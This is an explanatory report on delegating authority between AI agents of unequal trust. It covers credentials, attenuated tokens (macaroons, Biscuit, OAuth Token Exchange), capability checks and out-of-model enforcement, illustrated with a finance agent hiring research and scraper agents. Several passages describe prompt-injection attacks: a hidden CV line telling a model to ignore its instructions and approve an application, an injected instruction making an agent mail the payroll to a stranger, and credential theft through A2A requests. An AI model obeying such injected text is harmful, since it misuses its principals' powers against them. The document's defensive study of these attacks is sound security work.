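# Delegation and negotiation between AI agents of unequal trust

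## Delegation, trust and authority between AI agents

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of an AI agent as a large language model with access to tools, meaning the programs, databases and outside services it uses to get information and change things. The agent works in a loop. The software around the model gives it a list of tools, the model writes a structured request to use one, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model itself only produces text, so it can affect the world only through other programs that act on that text.

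Large tasks often go to several agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task among sub-agents and combines their results. The agent that hands over a task is the delegator, and the agent that takes it on is the delegatee. If the delegatee hands part of the work to another agent, they form a delegation chain, usually with a person at the top.

Suppose a company's treasurer works with a finance agent, F, which is allowed to read the company's accounts, draft payments and send mail. The treasurer wants a briefing on the markets where the company trades, so F asks R, a research agent run by another firm. R uses S, a scraper agent that collects text from web pages. Nobody at the company has heard of S. The company wants the briefing without letting R, S or anyone who can influence them use F's powers.

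### Credentials

F needs credentials to open the ledger and the mailbox. The technology publisher O'Reilly compares the usual kinds. An API key is a secret string that gives anyone who presents it access to a service, without identifying them or their purpose. A service account identifies a running program, so if three agents share one, their actions look the same in the logs. An OAuth token, which a service issues after a person clicks "Allow", grants limited access, but its designers assumed one person and one program. If F hands its token to R, R can do everything the token allows, but if F hands over nothing, no record connects R's actions to the treasurer's request.

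An agent can also hold a credential without having permission to use it in a particular way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a specific action for a specific person at that moment. For example, F's mail token may let it write to anyone, even though the treasurer meant it to write only to colleagues.

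### Why a model is a poor guard of its own powers

Telling F never to reveal account data and leaving the rest to the model's judgement would leave F open to prompt injection, which is text placed in what a model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may well do it.

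Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it by making the database treat user input as data and never run it as a command. A language model doesn't separate data from commands in this way. It predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who lacks them.

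Measured attack success rates vary a lot. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 percent. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. The average was higher in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, where an AI judge counted 19.6 percent of attack runs as compromises with no added defences in place. The best models do far better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. In another test, by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with fifteen tries succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8.

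Injection is therefore becoming a smaller problem for a company that runs a leading model inside its maker's own software, as F's owner can. But F's owner does not choose the model behind R, let alone the one behind S, and for those it seems safer to assume an attack success rate nearer the average. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of around 2 percent, and even that is uncomfortably high for an agent that reads outside text all day and can send mail from a finance department. David C advises putting the limits in ordinary deterministic software outside the model. A program that allows or refuses each action in this way is called a policy enforcement point.

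### What MCP and A2A connect

Two open protocols cover the connections in the example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to link AI applications with external systems (Agentic AI Foundation). Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. An MCP request names one tool and its arguments. In the announcement's sample request, the tool is "search" and the query is "otters". F would use MCP to query its ledger.

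Agent2Agent, A2A, which Google released in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, boils it down to four objects:

- The agent card is the published description of an agent's skills and address. Its owner writes it, so it is an advertisement before it is evidence.
- The task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as "working", "completed" or "rejected".
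- A message carries text, files or structured data between the two agents.
- The artifact is what the task produced, in this case the briefing.

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. F receives R's card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not R's model, memory, tools or plan, so F would not learn about S through the protocol.

MCP has rules for one program using a token to reach one server, and A2A lets agents find each other and talk. Neither protocol settles who may do what on whose behalf along the whole chain. O'Reilly points out that today's common protocols leave open a separate question, whether an action by R or S really derives from the treasurer's request.

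### Delegation, tool calls and task splitting

Splitting a task is only planning. If F breaks "prepare the quarterly outlook" into five steps and does all five itself, no other party gains any power or information.

An agent that calls a tool hands a step to something with little or no discretion. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes tools, such as a calculator or a database query, as primitives that have structured inputs and outputs, behave predictably and often finish in a single exchange. Agents plan, use several tools, keep track of a task over a long exchange and may behave less predictably.

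Delegation therefore hands over choices as well as work. R picks the sources, brings in S and judges when the briefing is good enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries and some means of establishing trust. The definition normally excludes tasks simple enough for a subroutine.

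The protocol does not reliably show whether an agent is delegating or just calling a tool. The A2A Project allows that an agent could offer a well-defined skill as an MCP tool, and Ghumare notes that in practice the same server supports both protocols. Suppose R's owner publishes a tool named "get_market_briefing". F's software records an ordinary tool call, but a language model behind the tool still reads the open web and selects what to report. F has therefore delegated, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing. It is more useful to ask whether the system receiving the request has choices to make, and whether text it reads can change them.

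The authority passed along with a task can be very small. In O'Reilly's example, a payer asks a bookkeeper agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to execute it. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money. Likewise, R can write about interest rates without seeing an account balance. As a rule, authority should only narrow as it passes down a chain of delegation, which engineers call attenuation.

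Responsibility is harder to assign. If the briefing is wrong and the company loses money on it, the treasurer, F's developers, R's owner and S's owner can each blame somebody else. Tomašev and colleagues warn that delegation between agents can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody can tell who is responsible.

### Trust, reputation, authority and skill

Trust is a delegator's own degree of belief that a delegatee will do a particular task competently and within its limits. This definition closely follows Tomašev and colleagues, who write of carrying out a task in line with explicit constraints and implicit intent. For a software agent, the belief can be as simple as a number in a settings file. The same paper also describes trust as a threshold that the delegator sets, which is a different quantity. The threshold is how sure the delegator has to be before it hands over the task, and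 it should rise with the stakes.

Reputation is the public record of how an agent has performed for others. It informs trust but doesn't determine it. R may have ten thousand satisfied customers for its market summaries, but F would still have good reason not to trust it with a tax filing. And a program that the company has used privately for years may deserve a good deal of trust from F even if it has no public record.

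An agent's authority defines which actions it may take, on which resources and for how long. Its skill is what it does well. An agent can have either without the other. F may draft payments even if it does so badly, and R could be the best agent on the market at reading balance sheets and still lack the authority to open this company's.

The word "capability" is confusing because the literature uses it for both skill and permission. Tomašev and colleagues mean skill when they write of matching tasks to capabilities. In security engineering, a "capability token" is an unforgeable credential that names the actions its holder may take, so the word means permission. A2A uses the word in a third sense, for the protocol features listed in an agent card's "capabilities" field, such as whether the agent can stream its updates. The agent's abilities go in a separate field named "skills". A delegator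 makes a serious mistake if it confuses skill with permission, and a sentence like "R has the capability to read financial accounts" could mean either that R understands them or that R is allowed to open them.

### The trust gradient

Trust usually falls from one agent to the next along a delegation chain, a decline called the trust gradient. (Aviation researchers coined the similar phrase "authority gradient" for a gap in rank or experience that hinders communication.) It makes most sense to measure the decline from the top of the chain, because the treasurer's company is the one whose ledger is at stake. R may trust S completely, perhaps because the same firm runs both, but the company has much less evidence about S than about R.

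At least four things can lower trust, and they are worth keeping apart because they call for different responses.

One is a weaker model, which makes more mistakes but isn't necessarily easier to hijack. In the public competition, a model's family and training method had more to do with its resistance to injection than its raw ability did, so even a capable delegatee can be easy to hijack.

R's unknown owner may have different aims from whoever gives R a task, which economists call the principal-agent problem. R might work perfectly and still favour sources that pay its owner, or keep a copy of every question a customer sends. A better model would not fix this, and might make the owner's aims easier to pursue.

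An agent's exposure to hostile text depends on what it reads. Because S's job is to read pages that anyone can write, it would be exposed even if it ran on the best available model and belonged to the most honest firm.

The last is the lack of a track record. This is a gap in the evidence rather than a fault in the agent, and it closes as the agent is used. Tomašev and colleagues list a delegator's options: do the task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, give it to an outside agent that has already earned trust, or try a new one. These options differ in cost and in how confident the delegator can be.

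A single trust figure is fine for deciding whether to delegate a task but rather bad for deciding what precautions to take. The definition above treats trust as the probability that the delegatee does the task competently, multiplied by the probability that, if so, it also stays within its limits. Suppose R, a very skilled agent whose owner F's company knows nothing about, has a 0.95 probability of competence and a 0.6 probability of staying within limits. Suppose also that an invoice sorter, which the company itself runs on a small, cheap model, has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95. Both agents then have a trust figure of 0.57, but the company should treat them very differently. It can catch most of the sorter's errors by checking invoices against its own records, whereas checking R's briefing will not reveal what R's owner did with the question.

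The sorter's place inside the company is also less reassuring than it seems. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents can bring their own memories, hidden instructions and credentials. In an example from O'Reilly, a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks a summarizing agent at the same firm for a digest. The summarizer then works on customer records that no policy gave it access to.

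F is the oddest case because the treasurer's trust in it should change even though its model, owner and record stay the same. The treasurer trusts F with the ledger before it reads R's briefing. Afterwards, the treasurer should trust it somewhat less for as long as that text from a stranger stays in its context. David C passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. It is therefore better to think of trust as applying to an agent in a given situation, with given text in its context, than to the agent permanently.

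### What crosses each link

Three things pass between a delegator and a delegatee. Authority goes down the chain, information goes down with it, and results come back up.

| Link | Authority going down | Information going down | Results coming up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer to F | Read accounts, draft payments, send mail | The request and the company's financial data | The briefing, draft payments |
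| F to R | Research the question and bring in other agents; no access to company systems | The question and the markets that matter to the company | A written briefing |
| R to S | Fetch pages from the web | Search terms and addresses | Page text, including anything hidden in it |

A company could get the authority column right and still have trouble with the other two. The question that F sends may reveal where the company plans to expand, and an attacker can get in through the results. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two maps of any such system, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where each piece of text came from and where it can go. S is at the bottom of the authority map, with almost no authority, but it is upstream of every other agent on the text map. The author of a web page that S collects has no place in the chain and no permissions, but if one sentence from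 that page survives R's summary, it will be read by F, which has the accounts open and can send mail.

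## Passing on less authority at each step

An injected sentence that reaches F can turn it into a confused deputy, a problem that programmers met long before language models existed.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

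Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permission to write the debugging output and Tymshare's permission to write the statistics, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission it was using.

Extra checks didn't help much. The compiler could have refused to write to any file with the billing file's name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone with legitimate access might have wanted output there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

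Hardy's solution is to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to that file. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not supply one.

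R could easily end up in the compiler's position, because it works for many customers. Suppose F's company and a competitor both subscribe to a news archive, and both lend R their access. If R keeps the two logins and uses whichever one works, it can answer one customer's question with reports that the other paid for. This can't happen if each request carries its own permission and R uses only that permission to answer it.

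F's own problem is harder because the treasurer did authorize F to read the ledger and send mail, so both permissions come with a legitimate request. A hidden instruction in R's briefing then gets the model to use them for something the treasurer never wanted. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code and would have used each capability only where its programmers had written it in, whereas a language model chooses where to use its capabilities.

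Permissions that travel with a request therefore stop R and S from borrowing authority that nobody gave them, but they don't stop F from misusing its own, which needs other defences. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns what untrusted data may influence. Preventing agents from borrowing authority depends mainly on how much authority each agent passes on.

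### Combining two scopes

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines an agent's scope as four sets:

- the resources it may use (Res)
- the types of action it may take (Act)
- the classes of data it may handle, such as public or confidential (Data)
- the pairs of actions that it must not combine in one session (Ban)

When one agent delegates to another, software outside the model combines the delegator's scope with the scope that the company has set for the delegatee's role:

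scope₁ ⊓ scope₂ = (Res₁ ∩ Res₂, Act₁ ∩ Act₂, Data₁ ∩ Data₂, Ban₁ ∪ Ban₂)

The delegatee gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but every prohibition that appears in either. No later agent can remove a prohibition, because taking the union of two sets never removes anything from them.

Suppose F has four actions and five resources. Two of the resources, a market-data service and the news archive, are outside services the company subscribes to, so R can use them without access to the company's own systems.

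| Agent | Actions | Resources | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | read, write, send, delete | ledger, payment drafts, mailbox, market-data service, news archive | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| R | read | market-data service, news archive | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| S | read | news archive | 1 × 1 = 1 |

If R tries to write to the archive, the policy enforcement point blocks it, because writing is in F's scope but not in R's. R can't get around this by hiring S and trying to grant it permission to read and write. The intersection of {read} with {read, write} is {read}, so S receives only permission to read, which R already had.

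Separate lists of actions and resources permit every action on every resource, so F's 20 pairs include some the treasurer didn't intend, such as deleting the ledger. To let F read the ledger but write only payment drafts, a company must specify which actions are allowed on which resources. Muruaga's model has an optional map for this.

The rule also doesn't require any scope to shrink. If the company had set R's role as broadly as F's, the intersection would be F's entire scope, and R could delete the ledger too. The rule guarantees only that nobody gains authority through delegation, so someone at the company still has to decide that R needs only two pairs.

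### Why the blast radius cannot grow

Muruaga turns the blast radius, everything that an agent could reach or damage if it were compromised, into something one can calculate. Each resource r has a number between 0 and 1, blast(r), for the damage that its misuse could do. Each agent p has a ceiling on the total and a running count of what the chain has already spent. Its blast radius is the set of resources that are in its scope and still fit within what is left:

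radius(p) = { r ∈ Res(p) : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − spent(p) }

The theorem is that each agent's radius lies inside its delegator's. The proof is by induction along the chain p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, where p₀ is the person at the top. For the step from p₀ to p₁:

1. Res(p₁) is the intersection of Res(p₀) with another set, so every resource in it is also in Res(p₀).
2. Ceilings can only fall along the chain, so ceiling(p₁) ≤ ceiling(p₀).
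3. p₁ inherits the amount that p₀ has spent and can only add to it, so spent(p₁) ≥ spent(p₀).
4. By steps 2 and 3, p₁ has no more left to spend than p₀. Any resource that fits within p₁'s remainder therefore fits within p₀'s.
5. By steps 1 and 4, every resource in radius(p₁) is also in radius(p₀).

These steps don't depend on p₀ being a person, so the same argument applies to every later link. In the example, S's radius lies within R's, R's within F's, and F's within the treasurer's.

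A real system could easily get step 3 wrong. Suppose the archive has a blast value of 0.1 and the market-data service 0.2, and that F has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.85. With 0.15 left, F can reach the archive but not the market-data service. If R inherits the 0.85, it can also reach only the archive. If R's count starts at zero, it can reach both services, although its scope is far narrower than F's. An attacker who controlled F could then get a fresh allowance by delegating to another agent.

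Copying the figure once, when F hands over the task, isn't enough either. If F keeps working, its count can overtake R's, so the system must update a shared account before every action.

Agents in a branching chain can overspend together even when each stays within its limit. If F hires two research agents, each inherits the 0.85 and may spend another 0.15, so together they can spend twice what F had left. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give the example of two agents with permission to make one purchase each, which will make two purchases between them. In their model, each agent reserves part of a shared budget before it acts. The system handles the reservations one at a time, so if the budget covers only one purchase, the second reservation fails.

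The theorem covers only which resources an agent can reach. What the agent can do to them is limited separately by its set of actions, which also can only shrink. This assumes that the attacker can't compromise the enforcement software or forge its signatures. Under that assumption, a company can work out the worst that S could do from S's scope and remaining budget, without knowing anything about S's model or owner.

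### Token Exchange and its record of actors

The news archive has never heard of S, so S's request has to carry some proof of what S may do. The established way to get one is Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify as Internet standard RFC 8693. Agents trade tokens at an authorization server, a central service that issues them. For R, the exchange could go like this:

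1. F sends R a token along with the task.
2. R presents that token to the server as the "subject token", which identifies the treasurer as the person on whose behalf R is working. R adds an "actor token" that identifies R itself, and asks for permission to read the archive.
3. The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token for the archive. In the standard's example, the new token is valid for one minute.

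The new token names the treasurer as its subject. In a field called "act" it names R as the current actor, with F nested inside as an earlier one. If S then makes an exchange of its own, S becomes the current actor, with R nested inside S and F inside R. (If R leaves out the actor token, the archive can't tell R from the treasurer. The standard calls this impersonation.)

The nested record does not limit the token's permissions. Under the standard, the archive must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". The permissions are in a separate "scope" field, which the server fills in according to its own policy. The standard allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but doesn't require it. A server could issue S a token that accurately records the treasurer, F, R and S but still carries all 20 of F's permissions.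 Muruaga also notes that OAuth's existing mechanisms can represent a chain without calculating any reduction at each step.

The record may not be reliable over several exchanges. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the path from one exchange to the next. Their Internet-Draft, a proposal for a standard, offers six ways to do so. A better record would help the company find out afterwards how S got involved, but the server would still be responsible for reducing S's permissions.

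### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token whose holder can reduce the authority it grants without asking anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed it in *Macaroons* (2014) as a more flexible version of the cookies that websites use to recognize logged-in visitors. It relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that calculates a short string from a secret key and a message. Nobody can produce the right string without the key, or work out the key from the string.

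Here is how F, R and S could use one for the archive:

1. The archive has a secret key, K. It picks a random identifier and calculates tag₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). F receives the identifier and tag₀.
2. F adds a condition, which the designers call a caveat: "operation = read". It calculates tag₁ = HMAC(tag₀, "operation = read") and sends R the identifier, the caveat and tag₁. F keeps tag₀ to itself.
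3. R adds "time before 18:00", calculates tag₂ = HMAC(tag₁, "time before 18:00"), and sends S the identifier, both caveats and tag₂.
4. S presents what it received. The archive starts from K, repeats the three calculations and checks that it arrives at tag₂. It then checks that S is asking to read and that it isn't yet 18:00.

To remove the time limit, S would need tag₁, which it can't recover from tag₂. S could add another caveat, but that would only narrow its permissions further, because the archive accepts only requests that satisfy every caveat. Macaroons therefore narrow permissions by intersection, as Muruaga's rule does.

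A macaroon from the archive works only at the archive, so F needs a second one from the market-data service to give R its two permissions. R passes only the archive macaroon on to S.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, a feature that Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. F could add a caveat requiring every request to the archive to include a recent approval from the company's own approval service. The company could then still refuse S's requests without having to issue S's token.

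The main drawback is that only the archive can check an archive macaroon, since the check requires K. R can't verify what F sent except by trying it, and a company gateway between S and the archive couldn't verify it either. Birgisson and colleagues sketch a public-key version that avoids this problem. They concede that macaroons' only real advantages over older certificate systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. Those could matter a good deal for agents that hand out short-lived permissions all day. Wei and Xiong use the same chain of hashes for the delegation credentials in their design.

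### Biscuit tokens

Biscuit, an open-source format with a project at the Eclipse Foundation, lets the holder narrow a token in much the same way but uses public-key signatures. One party signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A Biscuit token is a list of blocks, where the first grants rights and each later one adds checks that a request must pass.

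1. The issuer creates a fresh pair of keys. It signs the first block and the fresh public key with its own long-term secret key, and sends F the result along with the fresh secret key.
2. F writes a block with the check "read only" and creates another pair of keys. It signs the block and the new public key with the secret key it received, then deletes that key and sends R the longer token with the new secret key.
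3. R does the same for S and adds its own check.
4. The archive, or anyone else with the issuer's public key, verifies the first signature. Each block comes with the public key needed to verify the next.

A project discussion reposted by RustRepo compares this to the chains of signatures behind ordinary security certificates. If S changes or removes R's block, verification fails, and S can't rebuild the shorter token because R deleted the secret key that S would need. R can also seal the token, which prevents S from adding blocks but not from passing the token on unchanged.

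Biscuit's checks are queries in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, and can express fairly complicated conditions, but every verifier has to run a Datalog engine. Two recent proposals for agents differ on whether this is worthwhile. *AIP* (2026) uses Biscuit chains to carry delegated authority across both MCP and A2A. *InterSAGE* (2026) has the issuer sign an outer boundary and reduces all later narrowing to set intersections and signature checks. Set intersection would be enough for R and S, whose permissions are a short list of services and the word "read". Datalog would be more useful if the company wanted, say, to let R read only the reports that its licence allows it to share.

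*AIP* also explains why agents can't do the same with an ordinary JSON Web Token (JWT), the signed format that many OAuth systems use. The issuer's signature covers the whole token, so changing the permissions invalidates the signature, and signing a new token breaks the link to the issuer. Designers can work around this limit, which comes from how systems normally use JWTs. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a JWT-based format that lets any holder derive a narrower token offline.

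### Asking an issuer or narrowing offline

| | Token Exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the narrower token | Authorization server | Holder | Holder |
| What prevents widening | The server's policy | Chained keyed hashes | Chained signatures |
| Who can verify it | Depends on the token that the server issues | The service that made it | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
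| Contact with the issuer at each step | Yes | No | No |

A central issuer gives the company a chance to refuse. R would have to ask the server before S could receive anything, and the server could say no because nobody has approved S. However, this adds a delay at every step and makes all the agents depend on the server.

It is also unclear whose server this should be when F and R belong to different firms. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that OAuth works well for agents inside a single organization but may fall short across several, and that agents lack a clear way to narrow permissions when they delegate to other agents. *AIP* similarly objects that one proposed OAuth profile for agents needs an authorization server in every organization involved.

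Offline narrowing avoids these problems. In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, Asor (2026) aims to let any enforcement point confirm, without calling a server, that each token in a chain carries no more authority than the one before it. But then the company may not learn that S exists until S reaches the archive.

Neither approach can force R to narrow the authority it passes on. Macaroons are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so R could skip the time limit and send S its own macaroon. Systems can tie a token to a key that only R holds, which makes a copy useless to S. Even then, R could fetch whatever S asked for and pass it along. The company should therefore assume that S can reach anything R can reach, and choose R's permissions accordingly. Narrowing still helps protect an honest R against a bad S.

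Offline narrowing seems good enough for two subscription services that R may only read. If F ever had to delegate access to the ledger, the company would have good reason to accept the delay and run the issuer itself.

### Checking a chain from the last agent back

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine a central issuer with delegation by the agents themselves. A policy engine outside the model issues a signed capability token for one action on one resource, with a limit on the number of calls and an expiry time. An agent can delegate it to another agent in the same session under five conditions:

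- the action stays the same
- the resource stays the same
- the number of calls doesn't increase
- the expiry time doesn't move later
- the number of further hand-overs allowed goes down by at least one

Muruaga's rule reduces a large scope to a smaller one. Each AGENTCAP token already covers only one action on one resource, so F limits R's authority by choosing which tokens to delegate. F's 20 pairs would correspond to 20 tokens. F would delegate two of them to R, and R would delegate one of those two. The last condition also guarantees that every chain ends.

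Suppose F's token for reading the archive allows 20 calls in the next 60 seconds and two further hand-overs. F gives R 10 calls, 40 seconds and one hand-over, and R gives S 5 calls, 30 seconds and none. When S presents its token, a gateway in front of the archive works backwards:

1. It checks R's signature on S's token and confirms that S's limits fit within R's, using a copy of R's limits from the moment of delegation. It also checks that nobody has revoked the token.
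2. It does the same for R's token, with F's signature and F's limits.
3. It checks the policy engine's signature on F's original token.

The gateway rechecks the chain on every call and refuses the call if any check fails. If R had written 50 calls into S's token, R's signature would be genuine, but the chain would fail at the first step because 50 exceeds R's own limit of 10. A signature shows who set a limit, so the gateway has to check separately that they were entitled to set it.

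These conditions compare each token only with the one directly above it, so R could still give two scrapers 10 calls each. This is the branching problem again, and to prevent it the gateway would also need a shared count.

AGENTCAP also addresses part of the problem that capabilities leave unsolved in F's case. The company can mark details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, as sensitive. If the recipient's name then appears only in untrusted text, such as R's briefing, the policy engine issues no token, even though F is allowed to make payments. This protection depends on the company labelling its sources correctly.

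Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo (949 attacked cases) and InjecAgent (1,054), two benchmarks of injection attacks against agents that use tools. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either benchmark. Under attack, agents completed nearly as many of their legitimate tasks with AGENTCAP as without it, with a gap of at most 4.18 percentage points across the models tested. Each result comes from a single run, using policies the researchers wrote for the benchmark's own tools. The benchmarks provide better evidence about protecting one agent's tool calls than about long delegation chains. In a separate set of controlled scenarios, some with several agents, AGENTCAP blocked every unauthorized action.

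AGENTCAP would be easiest to use for agents inside one company, because it assumes that no tool call can bypass its software. R and S would have to send their archive requests through that software, and R's owner may not want that.

### Narrowed authority over A2A

A2A, the protocol F would use to hire R, doesn't supply any of this by itself. Wei and Xiong note that a signed agent card establishes who an agent claims to be, but doesn't limit the authority another agent passes to it.

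*A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, describes an attack on credential requests. In A2A, an agent can pause a task to ask for credentials. If S does this, the request reaches F through R, and the protocol doesn't identify S as the source. A compromised R can keep the credentials F sends back and reuse them for something else. The proposed remedy is for the request to carry a signed record of the chain, and for each credential to work only at one named service and only for the agent meant to hold it.

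In 2026, Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique published cA2A, one attempt to add narrowing to A2A. According to Wei and Xiong, cA2A adds credentials that agents can narrow and a record of where authority came from at each step.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested another prototype with several layers of checks in a simulated A2A workflow with four parties. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 adversarial scenarios. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the scenarios, so the result doesn't show how often real attacks would fail, and an attacker needs only one to succeed. The chain also had a fixed length, and the experiment left out agents that find new delegatees while they work, which is how R would hire S.

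## Enforcing limits outside the model and withdrawing them

A narrow token restrains R only if a program outside R's model checks it whenever R makes a request. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, turn this into a standard for judging a whole system. Even if an attacker writes every word an agent's model produces, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, a credential stolen from one agent must be useless anywhere else, and the logs must record on whose behalf each action took place.

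This untrusted-model standard assumes that an attack on R's model has already succeeded, so the success rate of attacks doesn't affect the result. The standard doesn't cover misuse within the limits. If F is allowed to write to anyone, the system still passes even when an injected instruction makes F mail the payroll to a stranger.

### Eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from the standard. In plain words:

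1. An agent's authority traces back, signature by signature, to a person who granted it.
2. Each delegation can narrow authority but never widen it.
3. A token works only for the agent that received it.
4. Tokens have short lives.
5. Keys and other secrets change automatically, so a stolen one soon stops working.
6. The company can revoke authority, and the news reaches every policy enforcement point promptly.
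7. A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to a delegation chain.
8. Software outside the model makes every authorization decision.

The other seven depend on the eighth, enforcement outside the model. A signature, an expiry time or an entry in a list of revoked tokens restrains an agent only if a program refuses requests because of it. If the model decides what to refuse, injected text can get it to accept an expired token. But outside enforcement isn't enough by itself, because even a strict program will let the wrong agent through if it accepts forged or overly broad tokens.

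Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a working demonstration in which the agents carry no tokens and know nothing about permissions. A policy engine, a program that evaluates access rules, allows each request only the permissions that the user and the agent share. A request with no user behind it gets nothing. The engine checks every actor in the chain, although the OAuth standard behind its tokens treats earlier actors as informational. (Red Hat's sample tokens also list the agent as the subject and the user as the actor, the reverse of the standard's order, so other software could misread who asked whom.)

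### What common frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi checked four widely used systems against the eight requirements: three frameworks for building multi-agent software (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorization specification. The evidence varies in strength. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and saw the agent's out-of-scope tool calls go through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they only read the specification.

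The three frameworks provided none of the eight by default. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks, so the result describes what a developer gets without extra work. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) notes that AutoGen is now in maintenance and has a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, so the AutoGen result matters mainly for older systems.

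MCP did better, with short-lived tokens and partial coverage of provenance, binding and outside enforcement, but it has no way to narrow authority at each step. The paper's tables are inconsistent on key rotation, revocation and audit. In one, MCP gets partial credit for rotation and revocation and none for audit. In another, it gets partial credit for audit and none for rotation or revocation.

Even this coverage depends on how a company sets up MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Clients must request tokens that work at only one server, which would stop an archive token from opening the ledger, but the specification guarantees this benefit only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that over 40 percent exposed tools without any authentication and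 that all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw.

### Binding a token to its holder

Someone who copies R's bearer token from a log file can use it as well as R can. Binding fixes this with a pair of keys:

1. R keeps a private key on its own machine. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into R's token.
2. When R presents the token, it also proves that it has the private key. With mutual TLS, it does so while setting up the encrypted connection. With a newer method called DPoP, it signs a short proof for each request.
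3. The archive compares the proof with the fingerprint. A thief who has the token but not the key fails the check.

The issuer must also verify that the key belongs to R. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, gives each one a cryptographic identity document and replaces it automatically. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) combines SPIFFE, which identifies the program, with Token Exchange, which carries the user's delegation.

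Binding stops others from using the token elsewhere, but it does not protect against an attacker who controls R itself, since R's machine will produce the proof for any request R makes.

### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi combined these pieces in a broker, a program of about 160 lines through which every tool call must pass. With F, R and S, it would work like this:

1. Each agent proves its identity with a SPIFFE-style document.
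2. The treasurer logs in, and the broker issues F a token that traces back to that login.
3. To hire R, F asks the broker for a new token. The broker confirms that F holds the old one, narrows the permissions to R's task, binds the token to R's identity and sets a short expiry time. R must do the same to hire S.
4. When S asks to read the archive, the broker checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, whether S is its holder and whether its conditions allow the request. No model takes part.
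5. The broker records the delegation chain in a tamper-evident log.
6. If the company revokes R's token, S's token stops working too.

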